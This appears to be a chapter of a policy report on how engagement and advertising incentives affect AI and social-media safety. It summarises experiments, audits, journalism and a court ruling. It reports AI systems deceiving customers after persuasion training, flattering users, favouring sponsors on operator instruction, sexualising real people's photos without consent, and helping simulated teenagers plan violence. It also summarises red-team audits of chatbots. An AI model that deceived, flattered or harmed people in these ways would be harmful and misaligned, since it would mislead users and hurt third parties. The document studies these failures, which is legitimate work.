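Staff accounts and internal documents describe many occasions when a revenue or engagement target took priority over a safety concern, but they can't show how the same product would have behaved with a different target. To find out, researchers run experiments in which they change the reward a system is optimized for, or what its operator tells it to promote, and measure how its behavior changes.

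### Models trained to win an audience

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open-weight language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to win over customers, voters and social media users. In the sales task, a model read a real description of an electronic product and wrote two pitches for it. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, simulated twenty customers with different personalities, who each commented on the pitches and chose one. El and Zou then trained the pitch-writing model on the pitch most customers preferred. In a second version of the training, the model also learned to predict the customers' comments.

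The election task used biographies of candidates for Congress, and the social media task used news articles. Each task had 1,024 training items and 1,024 test items. GPT-4o, a larger model, compared each new text with its source and flagged false or harmful content.

The table gives the results for training that included comments. The win rate is the share of contests the trained model won against the untrained version, so 50% means no gain.

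| Task and model | Win rate | Harm measured | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | Misrepresentation | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | Misrepresentation | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | Disinformation | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% |
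| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.8% | 5.5% |

False claims became more common in five of the six cases. One trained model's message to buyers described a watch case as silicone, although the product description did not mention the material. A post about a bombing changed "at least 78" deaths to 80. Populist rhetoric and encouragement of unsafe behaviour also increased in both models.

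The paper's best-known figures pair results from different training methods or models. Its summary pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing. The first figure is a gain of 6.3 percentage points in win rate from training without comments, while the second comes from training with comments. The paired election figures come from two different models.

The 14% increase is a rise from 2.3% to 2.6%, or about three more pitches in 1,024. When GPT-4o checked the untrained model's pitches three times, it flagged 18 in one run and 26 in each of the other two, so a difference of three could easily be noise. The result for Qwen's social media posts is much more reliable, because the number with false claims rose from about 17 to 49 in 1,024 and repeated checks gave similar counts.

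El and Zou repeated the experiment with simulated people defined by age, income and similar facts instead of personal biographies. Misrepresentation and populism rose again, by 18% and 19% on average. Election disinformation didn't change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell by 6%.

The reward probably caused much of the harm, because the simulated customers saw only the pitches and couldn't penalize a model for inventing facts. Holmstrom and Milgrom would expect similar harm from a worker paid only for the measured task. But the model also mattered, since the same reward made Qwen's social media posts less truthful and Llama's more truthful. Training a third copy of each model on randomly chosen texts would show how much of the change came from the extra training alone.

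The gain in persuasion carried over to human raters, who preferred the trained Llama's pitches in 520 of 925 comparisons (56%). The rise in false claims may carry over less well to real sales, because customers can check facts, write bad reviews and return the product. A large company would also normally combine a sales target with further safety training and output checks, but it would train for much longer than one pass through 1,024 examples. OpenAI's training service rejected the election data, but El and Zou note that it has no comparable restriction on training a model for sales or engagement.

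### Chatbots that flatter

People may reward a chatbot for flattering them or agreeing with them too much, even if it never states a false fact. Researchers call this behavior sycophancy. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how common it is in 11 models from companies including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic. The models approved of users' actions 49% more often than human advisers did. On posts from a Reddit forum where the community had judged the writer to be in the wrong, the models still took the writer's side 51% of the time.

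The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In the most realistic one, 800 participants each recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a chatbot over eight exchanges. Half got a chatbot that supported them, and half got one that criticised them. The supported group rated themselves about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale and were half a point less willing to make amends. In the other two experiments, participants imagined themselves in someone else's dispute, and the effects were larger. When people wrote to the other person, 75% of those who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received support.

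Yet people preferred the flattering chatbot. They rated its answers 9% higher in quality in the live conversation, trusted it more and were 13% more willing to use it again for similar questions. Neither telling participants that the advice came from an AI nor using a colder tone reduced its influence.

A company that trains its models on ratings has a problem, because the training would reward flattery. A company that bases decisions on how much people use its chatbot, as xAI is reported to have done with Grok, would have a similar problem, and so would one that needs subscribers to renew. Part of the harm falls on people who may never use the chatbot, such as a friend to whom the user doesn't apologize.

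However, Cheng and colleagues controlled the chatbot's behaviour through instructions rather than by training a model on ratings, so their experiments show how people respond to flattery but not how much of it commercial training would produce. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an overly flattering ChatGPT update and said that a new training signal based on users' ratings had contributed to the problem, which suggests that the risk is real.

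The comparison was also rather extreme. In an earlier version of the paper, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) explain that one chatbot had to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other had to treat them as the opposite. They left out a neutral version because people often interpreted neutral answers as approval. Most people would rather not talk to a chatbot that always blames them. A tactful chatbot that considered both sides might score better than either, in which case a company could reduce flattery without losing users.

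It is also uncertain how often the flattery did harm. The live conversations concerned fairly ambiguous conflicts, so some participants may have had nothing to apologise for. Nobody observed whether participants actually made amends or came back to the chatbot a month later.

### Sponsors inside the answer

Advertising could change an assistant's recommendations without further training, because an operator can tell it to favour a sponsor. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) describes an earlier test in which most of 23 leading models recommended a sponsored flight that cost about twice as much as the alternative when their instructions gently encouraged them to. The new study repeated the test with ten open-source models and two from OpenAI, running each experiment 100 times per model, and got a similar result.

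The operator's instruction changed the recommendation here, and the models' safety training did not prevent it. This is partly intentional, because travel companies rent a model to follow their instructions and may legitimately promote their partners. But users lose out when biased advice seems impartial.

The same study tested ways for users to protect themselves. The most effective was a request of about 30 tokens (words or parts of words) that asked for a table. It cut the rate of sponsored recommendations by a factor of 47 on average in the open-source models, enough to turn a rate of 70% into 1.5%, and to zero in the two OpenAI models. The models can evidently compare the flights fairly when a user asks them to. But only someone who suspects a bias is likely to ask, and an operator could rewrite its instructions to get around the request.

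In *GenAI Advertising* (2024), Brian Jay Tang and colleagues tested whether 179 participants would notice personalised ads that a chatbot worked into its answers. The participants struggled to detect the ads and preferred answers with hidden ones. The study is small, but it supports Acemoglu and colleagues' concern that users may mistake advertising for information.

Newer tools measure how visible such ads are. *LLMAdBench* (2026) asks people to compare two versions of an answer and say which ad is easier to notice, which they would rather click on and which version seems less manipulative. *AdSteer* (2026) uses a language model to estimate whether users would notice a link and click on it. This is cheaper than asking people, but someone still has to check the estimates against what people notice.

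The choice of score matters if a company later trains an assistant on it. *LLMAdBench* also compares how smoothly the versions read, and a smoother ad may be harder to recognise as an ad. An assistant trained for smoothness and clicks could learn to disguise advertising as advice, while a score for visibility or trust would discourage this.

None of these tests examined the advertising system of a large commercial assistant. OpenAI says it labels the ads in ChatGPT and keeps them from influencing the answers. If that is true, its system avoids the conflict in the flight test, although the company would still earn more from longer use.

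### What engagement ranking selects

Social media feeds are much older than chatbots, and researchers can study them in real use. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) audited Twitter in February 2023 for *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. Twitter's ranking algorithm predicted ten kinds of engagement, such as whether a user would reply to a tweet or stay on it for two minutes.

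A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter would have shown each of 806 users. The researchers also collected the ten newest tweets from the accounts each person followed. Participants then answered questions about all of these tweets in random order.

The tweets Twitter selected expressed more anger than the newest tweets, by 0.47 standard deviations. If the scores followed a bell curve, the average selected tweet would be angrier than about 68% of the newest ones. The selected tweets were also more partisan and more hostile to political opponents, by 0.24 standard deviations each, and they left readers feeling worse about those opponents. Readers liked the selected tweets slightly more overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, but liked the selected political tweets less, by 0.18.

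The engagement target is the most likely explanation, because the ranking was built to predict engagement and angry posts tend to attract it. The comparison doesn't fully isolate the target's effect, though, because Twitter also added posts from accounts that people didn't follow. Readers also judged each tweet immediately after seeing it, so we learn little about their opinions a month later.

In a further analysis, Milli and colleagues reordered each person's roughly 20 tweets by what that person said they wanted to see. The new order was less angry and less partisan, but mainly because it dropped tweets from the other political side and tweets hostile to the reader's own side. Hostility towards opponents stayed about the same. Asking users what they want may therefore do little to reduce harm to other people. However, the researchers had only about 20 tweets per person to choose from,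 and a platform with millions might find polite tweets from opponents that users would welcome.

Research on Google's products has found less cause for concern. Studies that Milli and colleagues review found that viewers often reached extreme YouTube channels through subscriptions or links from other sites. In those cases, the users' own choices mattered more than the ranking. Before these studies, people had suspected that YouTube's recommendations led viewers to such channels step by step.

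### Turning the algorithm off, and on

The largest experiments took place inside Meta. Around the 2020 US election, academics working with the company switched randomly chosen Facebook and Instagram users from the usual feed to a chronological one. In related experiments, they reduced reshared posts, showed fewer posts from like-minded sources or removed political ads. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports that people with the chronological feed used the platforms less and saw quite different political content, but that the researchers detected no effect on their polarisation or political attitudes. The other changes did not reduce polarisation either.

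Nick Clegg, then still at Meta, presented these results as evidence that the platforms' main features do not by themselves cause harmful polarisation. Critics think this claims too much. In a 2024 letter to the journal *Science*, Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues pointed out that Meta had introduced emergency measures around the election to limit misinformation. The experiment may therefore have compared the chronological feed with a version of the algorithm that showed less misinformation than usual. Their main concern was the results on unreliable news, but the same problem could affect the results on political attitudes.

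Gauthier and colleagues ran an experiment on X in the summer of 2023. X let people choose between a chronological and an algorithmic feed, so the researchers didn't need the company's help. They paid nearly 5,000 users to stay on a randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, those assigned to the algorithmic one used X more than those who stayed. They were also 4.7 percentage points more likely to have the same policy priorities as Republicans and 5.5 points more likely to consider the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. Switching users from the algorithmic feed to the chronological one had no comparable effect.

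The algorithm led users to follow conservative activists, whose posts continued to appear after it was switched off. This may explain the difference in results. An experiment like Meta's, which only removes the algorithm, could then find no effect even if the algorithm had already changed people's views. But only 24% of participants had started with the chronological feed, and they may have differed from other users in ways that made them easier to influence.

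Neither switch on X had a measurable effect on hostility between the parties, which is consistent with this part of Meta's result. The study can't show whether the political shift came from optimising for engagement or from something else in X's design. An algorithm could favour one side because its posts attract more clicks or because the owner prefers them, and these causes would need different remedies.

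### Changing the order of the posts

Researchers can use a browser extension to test their own feed ranking on a platform that has not agreed to take part. Piccardi and colleagues (2024) did this on X in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*. They used a language model to find posts that expressed partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes, and moved them up or down in the feed. After about a week, people who saw fewer such posts felt roughly two points warmer towards the other party on a 100-point scale.

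*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five new rankings on 9,386 users of Facebook, X and Reddit for six months around the 2024 election. Some promoted constructive posts, and one of these also demoted toxic posts. Another added news from reliable sources. On average, the five rankings narrowed the gap between people's feelings towards their own party and the other by 1.5 points out of 100. They had no measurable effect on well-being, knowledge of the news or support for political violence, and users reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms.

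The effect on polarisation was only just statistically significant. The researchers tested ten main outcomes, and ten independent tests at the 5% level have about a 40% chance of producing at least one false positive. The finding is more believable because Piccardi's experiment produced a similar one.

The effects on use matter more for the companies' incentives. The new rankings reduced active time by 22 seconds a day on Facebook and 12 seconds on Reddit but increased it by 19 seconds on X. Stray and colleagues conclude that healthier ranking doesn't necessarily conflict with a business that depends on engagement. For some changes, R′, the theory section's term for the effect of safety spending on revenue, may be close to zero or positive.

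Losing 22 seconds a day might matter to a company. If the average person spent 30 minutes a day on Facebook, 22 seconds would be 1.2% of that time. If advertising income fell in proportion, the loss would be eight times what Meta allowed one of its teams to cost it in 2025, which was 0.15% of revenue. An earlier field experiment by George Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues also found that toxic content increases engagement, so some safety measures probably cost money.

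Unlike the simulated markets, the feed studies tested commercial products with real users, and the changed rankings caused the measured effects. But the studies mostly measured political attitudes, and a ranking that has no effect on polarisation could still show a teenager too much about dieting or send scam ads to the people most likely to fall for them.

### An experiment that only a platform could run

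Meta or Google could test the effect of engagement targets on a chatbot by training two copies of the same model with the same safety training and counting return visits towards the reward for only one. The company would then assign the copies to users at random, follow them for several months and record crises and signs of dependence as carefully as return visits. It could also randomly give some users an assistant with ads and others the paid version for free. That would separate the effect of the business model from differences between people who choose to pay and people who don't.

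An experiment to test whether an engagement target increases serious harms has to be very large, because such harms are rare. Suppose a harm affects one user in 10,000 and the target increases that rate by half. The company would need about 800,000 users in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase. Stray and colleagues had fewer than 10,000 users in total, but Meta could include groups of 800,000 in an ordinary product test.

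Browser extensions change only what volunteers see on a desktop computer, although most people use social media on their phones. Experiments with them also can't show how journalists, politicians and influencers would adapt if anger no longer brought them a large audience. A platform could study this by changing the feed for everyone in a city or country. Stray and colleagues expect the benefits to be larger if everyone's feed changed, but nobody outside the companies can test this.

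Researchers who want a platform's help have to accept its terms. In the 2020 experiments, the academics decided what to publish, but Meta's staff handled the raw data. Michael Wagner, the project's independent observer, considered the studies rigorous but described the arrangement as "independence by permission". A company can refuse the next request or agree only to studies of questions that it doesn't mind having answered.

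Researchers who study a platform without its permission can lose access to it. In February 2023, the same month as the audit by Milli and colleagues, Twitter announced that it would end the free data access the audit relied on. In 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who had collected political ads through volunteers' browsers. Facebook said it was protecting users' privacy.

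Since October 2025, the European Union's Digital Services Act has also let vetted researchers request internal data from very large platforms and search engines to study serious risks in the EU. Researchers apply through a national regulator and must be independent of commercial interests and able to protect the data. The European Commission's examples of this data include the results of a platform's own tests of new features. However, the law doesn't let researchers order a new experiment, so they can't get results about a harm the company never measured.

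## What deployed products were seen to do

Anyone can observe what a product does in public without its maker's cooperation. On 29 December 2025, according to The Independent, X gave users a feature for altering real photographs with Grok, xAI's chatbot. A user could ask Grok's public account to undress someone in a photograph, or to put them in a bikini or a sexual pose, and Grok would post the result publicly on X.

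Interest surged on 31 December, when Elon Musk shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) reported in the *New York Times* article *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in nine days, compared with about 312,000 in the nine days before. The women in the altered pictures included actresses, influencers and ordinary users. One of them replied that she had not given permission and demanded that the picture be deleted.

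### Two counts of the images

The *Times* and the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a group that campaigns against online abuse, separately estimated how many of the images were sexualised.

| | *The New York Times* | Center for Countering Digital Hate |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 31 December to 8 January | 29 December to 8 January |
| Images from Grok | 4.4 million | 4.6 million |
| Images examined | 525,000 from 1 to 7 January | Random sample of 20,000 |
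| Method | Two AI models, with manual checks on a selection | AI-assisted analysis, with manual review |
| What counted | Sexualised images of women | Sexualised images of women, men or children, including people in swimwear or underwear |
| Estimate | At least 1.8 million (41%) | 3.0 million (65%), including 23,000 of children |

The totals differ mainly because the Center counted more kinds of pictures. The Independent reports that almost two million of the Center's three million images showed women, which is close to the *Times* figure. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* gives a count of 12,995 sexualised images in the sample, a random sample large enough to estimate the share to within about one percentage point. The estimate for children is less precise because it is based on only 101 images. From sampling error alone, the true number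 could be anywhere between roughly 19,000 and 28,000.

Both counts are based on what the images show, so neither measures how many of the people pictured had consented. The Center is also not neutral, since Musk sued it in 2023 over its research on hate speech. A court dismissed the suit, and an appeal was pending when the estimates came out. But the Center's estimate for images of women closely matches that of the *Times*, which makes bias less of a concern.

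X was slow to remove sexualised images of children that Grok had posted. South West Londoner's *Concerns rise over online harm after data reveals scale of sexualised images* reports that 29% of those in the sample were still on the platform on 15 January.

### What former staff say about the cause

In *Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users*, Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin of *The Washington Post* looked for the causes inside the company, using documents and interviews with more than half a dozen former employees of X and xAI. Two people told them that Musk, after leaving his government post in May 2025, promoted a new metric called "user active seconds", which measures how long people spend talking to Grok. Two said that xAI's safety team had two or three members for most of 2025, while OpenAI and other rivals had dozens on similar teams. Two also said that safety staff at X had repeatedly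 warned managers that the AI tools could produce illegal sexual images of children or celebrities.

The reporters did not name the people behind these claims, and Musk, xAI and X did not answer their questions. Other parts of the account are based on documents. The *Post* obtained a waiver that asked staff to accept work with sexual and disturbing content, and two former employees confirmed receiving it. The *Post* also verified source code containing the instructions for Grok's companion characters. One character had to be jealous and possessive, and another had to leave users "breathless and wanting more right now". These instructions are strong evidence that xAI designed the companions to hold users' attention, but they do not directly concern the photo editing.

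The size of the safety team is less certain. Herald Business, citing a report in *The Information*, says the team had about six people in late 2025 and later shrank. Both numbers could be right if the team grew during the year or if the sources disagreed about who belonged to it. Either number is tiny for a company whose models made 10 billion images a month in early 2026. Its parent company, SpaceX, disclosed that image count when it sold shares to the public.

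A larger team would still have faced some of the same problems. Platforms typically find images of child sexual abuse by matching them against a database of known images, so they miss newly generated ones. X's safety staff saw the complaints, but the engineers who could repair the model worked at xAI, and two people told the *Post* that the safety staff struggled to find out which team there to contact. Three senior employees who oversaw product safety, AI safety and model behaviour announced their departures in early December, just before the feature appeared.

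Usage rose during the scandal. On 6 January, X's head of product announced the highest engagement in the company's history, without mentioning the images. Average daily downloads of the Grok app were 72% higher from 1 to 19 January than on the same dates in December, according to the research firm Sensor Tower. Publicity may explain much of this increase, and downloads don't measure income, but there is no sign in these figures that users punished the company.

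X called the incidents "isolated cases" and blamed a failure of its safeguards, according to Knobloch in *Media report*. The claim that the cases were isolated is hard to reconcile with an estimate of 1.8 million images. Musk said that he knew of no naked images of minors and that Grok refuses illegal requests, though people sometimes trick it. His statement about naked images could be true even if the Center's estimate is right, because the Center also counted children in swimwear and sexual poses.

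The evidence supports the claim that xAI used sexual content to attract users and that managers heard warnings about where this could lead. Knobloch raises the possibility that xAI wanted the deepfakes to make X more interesting, but the evidence does not establish that anyone planned for users to undress strangers.

### What the restrictions changed

X first limited image generation on its site to paying users, on 8 or 9 January (reports differ). The number of images fell significantly. Critics objected that X was now charging for abuse, and Bloomberg Government's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) noted that the separate Grok app still made images for free. On 14 January X announced that Grok's public account would no longer put real people in revealing clothing for any user, and promised further blocks where such images are illegal. Conger and colleagues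 found that the account then ignored most requests for bikinis but still produced images of people in leotards and one-piece bathing suits.

The Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images* describes how nine Reuters reporters tested the Grok chatbot. They gave it clothed photographs of themselves and one another and told it that the person pictured had not consented. Between 14 and 16 January, Grok made sexualised images in response to 45 of 55 prompts (82%). In 31 of those 45 cases, the reporters had also warned it that the subject was especially vulnerable. On 27 and 28 January, Grok complied with 29 of 43 prompts (67%). xAI's only reply to Reuters was "Legacy Media Lies".

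NDTV's *Grok Creates Sexualised Images Even When Told Subjects Don't Consent* adds that Reuters could not tell whether xAI had changed anything between the two rounds. If xAI had changed nothing, a gap at least this large would still occur by chance about one time in ten. ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta's Llama declined all the identical or nearly identical prompts the reporters gave them, so rivals were using technology that could refuse such requests.

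X therefore stopped most of the public harm but left much of the private harm in place. A picture on a public feed usually hurts the person in it more than one on a stranger's phone, so it made sense to start with the public account, which was also the part that journalists and regulators could see most easily.

xAI might hesitate to go further because adult content seems to attract much of Grok's traffic. Desmarais (2026), in *Elon Musk's Grok still being used to generate explicit images*, reports that an overwhelming majority of the Grok content a think tank examined from mid-January showed nudity or sexual activity. After SpaceX's listing, two former employees told *The Information* that adult content made up more than half of Grok's traffic. Much of this content may show imaginary adults and harm nobody, but a company that depends on such traffic has a financial reason to keep its filters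 loose, and loose filters also let through sexual images of real people.

### Other assistants and younger users

The Center for Countering Digital Hate also ran one of the few tests that put the same dangerous questions to many assistants. Working with CNN, its researchers posed as 13-year-old boys and asked ten chatbots for help planning violent attacks. International Business Times UK's *AI Chatbots Fail Safety Tests* reports that the researchers set up two accounts, one American and one Irish, ran 18 scenarios, and collected 720 responses.

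Perplexity, an AI search service, helped every time, and Meta AI helped in 97% of cases. Gemini, Microsoft's Copilot and ChatGPT each helped in more than half of cases. Copilot wrote that it needed to "be careful" and then gave detailed advice on rifles. Only Claude and Snapchat's My AI refused in more than half of cases.

Meta said it "took immediate steps to fix the issue identified", according to AFP's *'Happy (and safe) shooting!'*. Google objected that the researchers had tested an older model, and said its current model gave no useful information beyond what a library holds.

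The *Online Harms AI Audit* (Steel, Owen and Bridgman, 2026), a later study from McGill University in Canada, is relevant to both replies. The team used an AI system to play a determined user who pressed each assistant for harmful content over several turns. The six categories of content included incitement to violence, the bullying of children and encouraging children to harm themselves. The team made up to 60 attempts on each assistant, in English and French. The public version of Gemini produced the full harmful content in 67% of attempts, ChatGPT in 38% and Meta AI in 5%.

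Meta AI did well because a classifier blocked harmful requests before the model could answer. Steel and colleagues call this approach blunt but effective. The two studies differ too much to be treated as a test and a retest. The persistent questioning should have raised Meta AI's failure rate from the earlier test, while the strict definition of a harmful answer should have lowered it. Still, a drop from 97% to 5% is so large that Meta had probably changed something important. Google's defence looks weaker, since Steel and colleagues found no improvement in a newer Gemini model.

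Steel and colleagues disclose that they used Claude to help write their code and text. That could raise doubts about Claude's excellent result, but a model from a company outside the test scored the answers, and people reviewed the transcripts.

Common Sense Media, an American organisation that rates media and technology for families, worked with a Stanford laboratory to test ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI. It judged all four unsafe for teenagers who want mental-health support. According to its report, *AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (2025), the assistants had become better at handling explicit mentions of suicide, but their safeguards weakened as conversations grew longer.

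Common Sense Media gives each product an overall risk rating, and it rates Meta AI "unacceptable", its worst grade. Its report *Meta AI* states that self-harm detection failed even when testers used teenagers' accounts and said openly that they were harming themselves. In September 2025, the organisation rated Gemini's versions for children and teenagers "high risk" because they seemed to be the adult product with extra filters (*Google's Gemini Platforms for Kids and Teens Pose Risks Despite Added Filters*, 2025). Google disputed parts of the method but admitted that some answers "weren't working as intended" and said it had added protections, according to Business Standard.

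ChatGPT's risk rating got worse. Business Standard listed it as "moderate" in 2025, and Common Sense Media now rates the GPT-5 version "high". The model may have become riskier for teenagers, or the raters may have become stricter, since these grades depend on judgement more than the percentages do.

### Do the results follow the money?

The table sets the comparable results beside each firm's main source of income. A dash means that the researchers did not test the product.

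| Assistant | Firm's main income | Helped "13-year-olds" plan violence | Gave a determined user the full harmful content | Sexualised a photo without consent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta AI | Advertising | 97% | 5% | Declined |
| Gemini | Advertising | Over 50% | 67% | Declined |
| Snapchat's My AI | Advertising | Under 50% | – | – |
| Copilot | Business software and cloud | Over 50% | – | – |
| ChatGPT | Subscriptions | Over 50% | 38% | Declined |
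| Perplexity | Subscriptions | 100% | – | – |
| Claude | Business customers and subscriptions | Under 50% | 2% (developer version) | – |
| Grok | Advertising and subscriptions | – | – | 82%, then 67% |

A company's reliance on advertising doesn't predict these results. Snap, which earns most of its revenue from ads, did better on violence than Perplexity, which relies on subscribers. Meta AI was close to the worst in one study and close to the best in another, although Meta's business model had not changed in between.

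This is weaker evidence against the theory than it may seem. Advertising should matter most for harms that grow with use, and a teenager who asks about rifles is of little value to advertisers. The tests in the table measure whether an assistant refuses dangerous requests, not how hard it tries to prolong a conversation.

A small piece of evidence suggests that advertising alone doesn't explain why assistants prolong conversations. Slides from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, published by Better Internet for Kids (2026), give the rate of follow-up prompts as 99% for GPT-5 and 9% for GPT-4. OpenAI released GPT-5 half a year before it put ads in ChatGPT, so it was already building an assistant that kept conversations going when it depended on subscriptions. Follow-up questions are often useful, but Common Sense Media objects that a teenager in trouble needs a referral to a person instead.

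In July 2026 Common Sense Media (2026) rated the AI answers in Google Search an "unacceptable" risk for children, a worse grade than Google's Gemini received. The researchers ran more than 2,600 searches from child accounts with Google's SafeSearch filter on, according to Android Authority's *Google Search AI is under fire after safety report slams its safeguards* (2026). Parents and schools can turn Gemini off, but they cannot turn off the AI answers in Search, where Google earns most of its advertising income. This fits the idea that a firm is least willing to restrict the product that funds the rest of its business. But the two assessments came ten months apart, and a search engine has to answer in one step, without the clues that a longer conversation provides.

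Steel and colleagues suggest an incentive that applies to every firm in the table. An assistant that refuses too often loses users to a rival, so competition corrects excessive caution. When a chatbot harms someone, the firm rarely loses that person as a customer, and often nobody else hears about the harm.

Meta's filter looks like an exception, because it blocks requests bluntly enough to annoy people. This may be because Meta reports no separate income from its assistant and so has little to lose by annoying a few users. Another failure may also have been unusually damaging, because Meta was facing trials and senators' questions about children after its chatbot rules leaked. If so, the company responded to a larger expected penalty, as the theory predicts.

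Grok is the hardest case to interpret, because several explanations predict the same behaviour. xAI was measuring the time people spent with its chatbot. Grok ranked dozens of places behind ChatGPT in Apple's app store, and race models predict that a firm in that position will take more risks. Musk also likes provocative products and has no superior who can overrule him. Meta was also behind OpenAI and depends far more on attention, yet its model refused to undress the reporters. So neither advertising nor a poor position in the race is enough to explain what Grok did. Musk's preferences and the tiny safety team probably mattered too.

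### Releases that firms held back

Firms sometimes give up or postpone a product. In October 2025 Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's consumer AI business, said Microsoft would not offer simulated erotica. About a week earlier, OpenAI's chief executive had announced that ChatGPT would allow erotica for verified adults. Outsiders can check whether Copilot refuses such requests, but Suleyman's reasons are harder to establish. He may simply believe such chatbots are harmful. The refusal also cost Microsoft little. Most of its customers are employers who would not want erotica in their office software, and Microsoft owns a large stake in OpenAI, so it would share in any profit from the feature.

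Mark Zuckerberg said in September 2026 that Meta had delayed one of its Muse models over safety and security concerns. He mentioned the delay while suggesting that the AI industry did not need a general slowdown, so the example helped his argument. Companies also delay models for other reasons. In May 2025 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Meta had delayed its largest Llama 4 model because engineers were struggling to improve it enough. To confirm that safety motivated the Muse delay, outsiders would need the original release date, the test results that caused concern, and a list of what Meta changed before release.

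Google announced Gemini 4 Argon at the end of September 2026 and initially restricted access to it. A gradual release catches faults early, saves scarce computing power and rewards favoured customers, and for the first few weeks outsiders would be unable to tell which of these was the motive. The conditions for widening access would be better evidence. If Google opened the model to everyone on a fixed date regardless of what the early tests found, the restriction would have been mostly commercial.

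These cases are still some evidence of commitment, since a firm that cared only about speed would not have held back, whatever its other reasons. But Microsoft hardly needed the product in question, and Meta and Google still intended to sell their models. Stronger evidence would be a firm permanently withdrawing a popular, profitable feature before any journalist or regulator noticed a problem.

### How soon firms tell outsiders

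In 2026 Meta and Google both disclosed that their models had entered outside companies' systems during tests. Such admissions are embarrassing, so making them counts in a firm's favour. Their timing is harder to judge, because a late disclosure can reflect either poor monitoring, which delays discovery, or reluctance to disclose what the firm has found. To tell these apart, readers need the dates of the incident, its discovery and its disclosure. The firm should also state when it warned the victim, who may need the information long before the public does.

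Even a full set of dates would make the firms look somewhat better than they are. Incidents that a company never discovers or admits are missing from the record, so the known delays are probably shorter than the typical one. Victims can also force a company to respond by finding the intrusion themselves, and a prompt statement after that is weak evidence of what the company would have done otherwise.

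OpenAI sets its own threshold for reporting users to the police, and one case shows how much can depend on it. In June 2025 the company banned a user who had discussed gun violence with ChatGPT. Steel and colleagues recount that roughly a dozen employees reviewed the account and that some urged the company to contact the police. OpenAI's leaders decided that the threat was not "credible and imminent" and did not report it. Eight months later the same person killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, Canada. OpenAI later apologised and lowered its threshold.

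A lower threshold will also send the police more reports about people who would never have hurt anyone, so the original rule was not obviously careless. But people outside OpenAI learned of the decision only after the shooting. Grok's image editing has a similar history. An employee who worked on the image generator told the *Post* that requests to undress people were common from the spring of 2025, and estimated that Grok complied with about 90% of them. That June, a post on X about the problem drew more than 27 million views. X restricted the feature the following January, after the pictures had reached the front pages and governments had begun to investigate.

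## Fines, settlements and share prices

Courts and regulators can make a firm pay for more of the harm it causes, which in theory should lead it to spend more on prevention. New Mexico's child-safety case against Meta is one of the largest tests of this theory so far. It went to trial twice in 2026, once over what Meta had told young people and once over its platforms' effects on them.

The first trial ended on 24 March. The jury had to decide how many people under 18 in New Mexico had used Meta's platforms because Meta had not properly informed them of the risks. It found 75,000 violations of the state's consumer law and imposed the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each, a total of $375 million.

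In the second trial, Judge Bryan Biedscheid had to decide without a jury whether Meta had created a public nuisance, an unreasonable interference with a right that everyone shares. Meta's lawyers compared the company to a polluting factory. They argued that a court may order a factory to stop its emissions and repair the damage, but may not close it or change what it makes. Biedscheid accepted the comparison and used it against Meta. The New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026) treats the platforms as the factory, their content and advertising as its product, and the psychological harm and sexual exploitation of children as its pollution.

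On 6 August Biedscheid ordered Meta to pay another $567 million into a fund, of which $420 million is for treating young people. The state's expert had proposed a 15-year programme. Biedscheid allowed five years and reduced the sum further because other platforms share the blame.

Biedscheid also ordered Meta to prevent users under 18 in New Mexico from having romantic or sexualised conversations with its chatbots, and to stop adults from simulating such conversations with a minor. Meta had said it was surprised that people did not use the chatbots as instructed. Biedscheid was unimpressed because Meta had spent much of the trial explaining how often teenagers get around its safety tools.

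Most of the order concerns Facebook and Instagram themselves. It limits teenagers to a combined 90 hours a month on the two platforms, or about three hours a day. This would affect only heavy users, such as the 1% of New Mexico's teenage Facebook users who spend at least 290 minutes a day on it. Meta must also hide "like" counts from teenagers by default and stop most notifications at night and during school hours.

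Biedscheid did not restrict infinite scrolling, automatic video play or the recommendation algorithms, although he found that they encourage addictive use. He reasoned that restricting them might violate the First Amendment or Section 230, the federal law that protects platforms from liability for what users post. He also reasoned that strict limits would push teenagers towards Meta's competitors, since only Meta was before the court. Sophia Choukas-Bradley, a psychologist quoted in *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta* (Huamani and Schuettler, 2026), was disappointed because she considers these features important causes of problematic use.

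The judgment is better evidence about social media in general than about AI products. The chatbot order takes up three short paragraphs of its 68 pages. One of the state's experts estimated that a tenth of New Mexicans aged 11 to 17 have a mental-health problem they would not have had without social media. Meta's experts replied that scientific studies do not establish causation, but Biedscheid found the state's evidence more persuasive as a whole.

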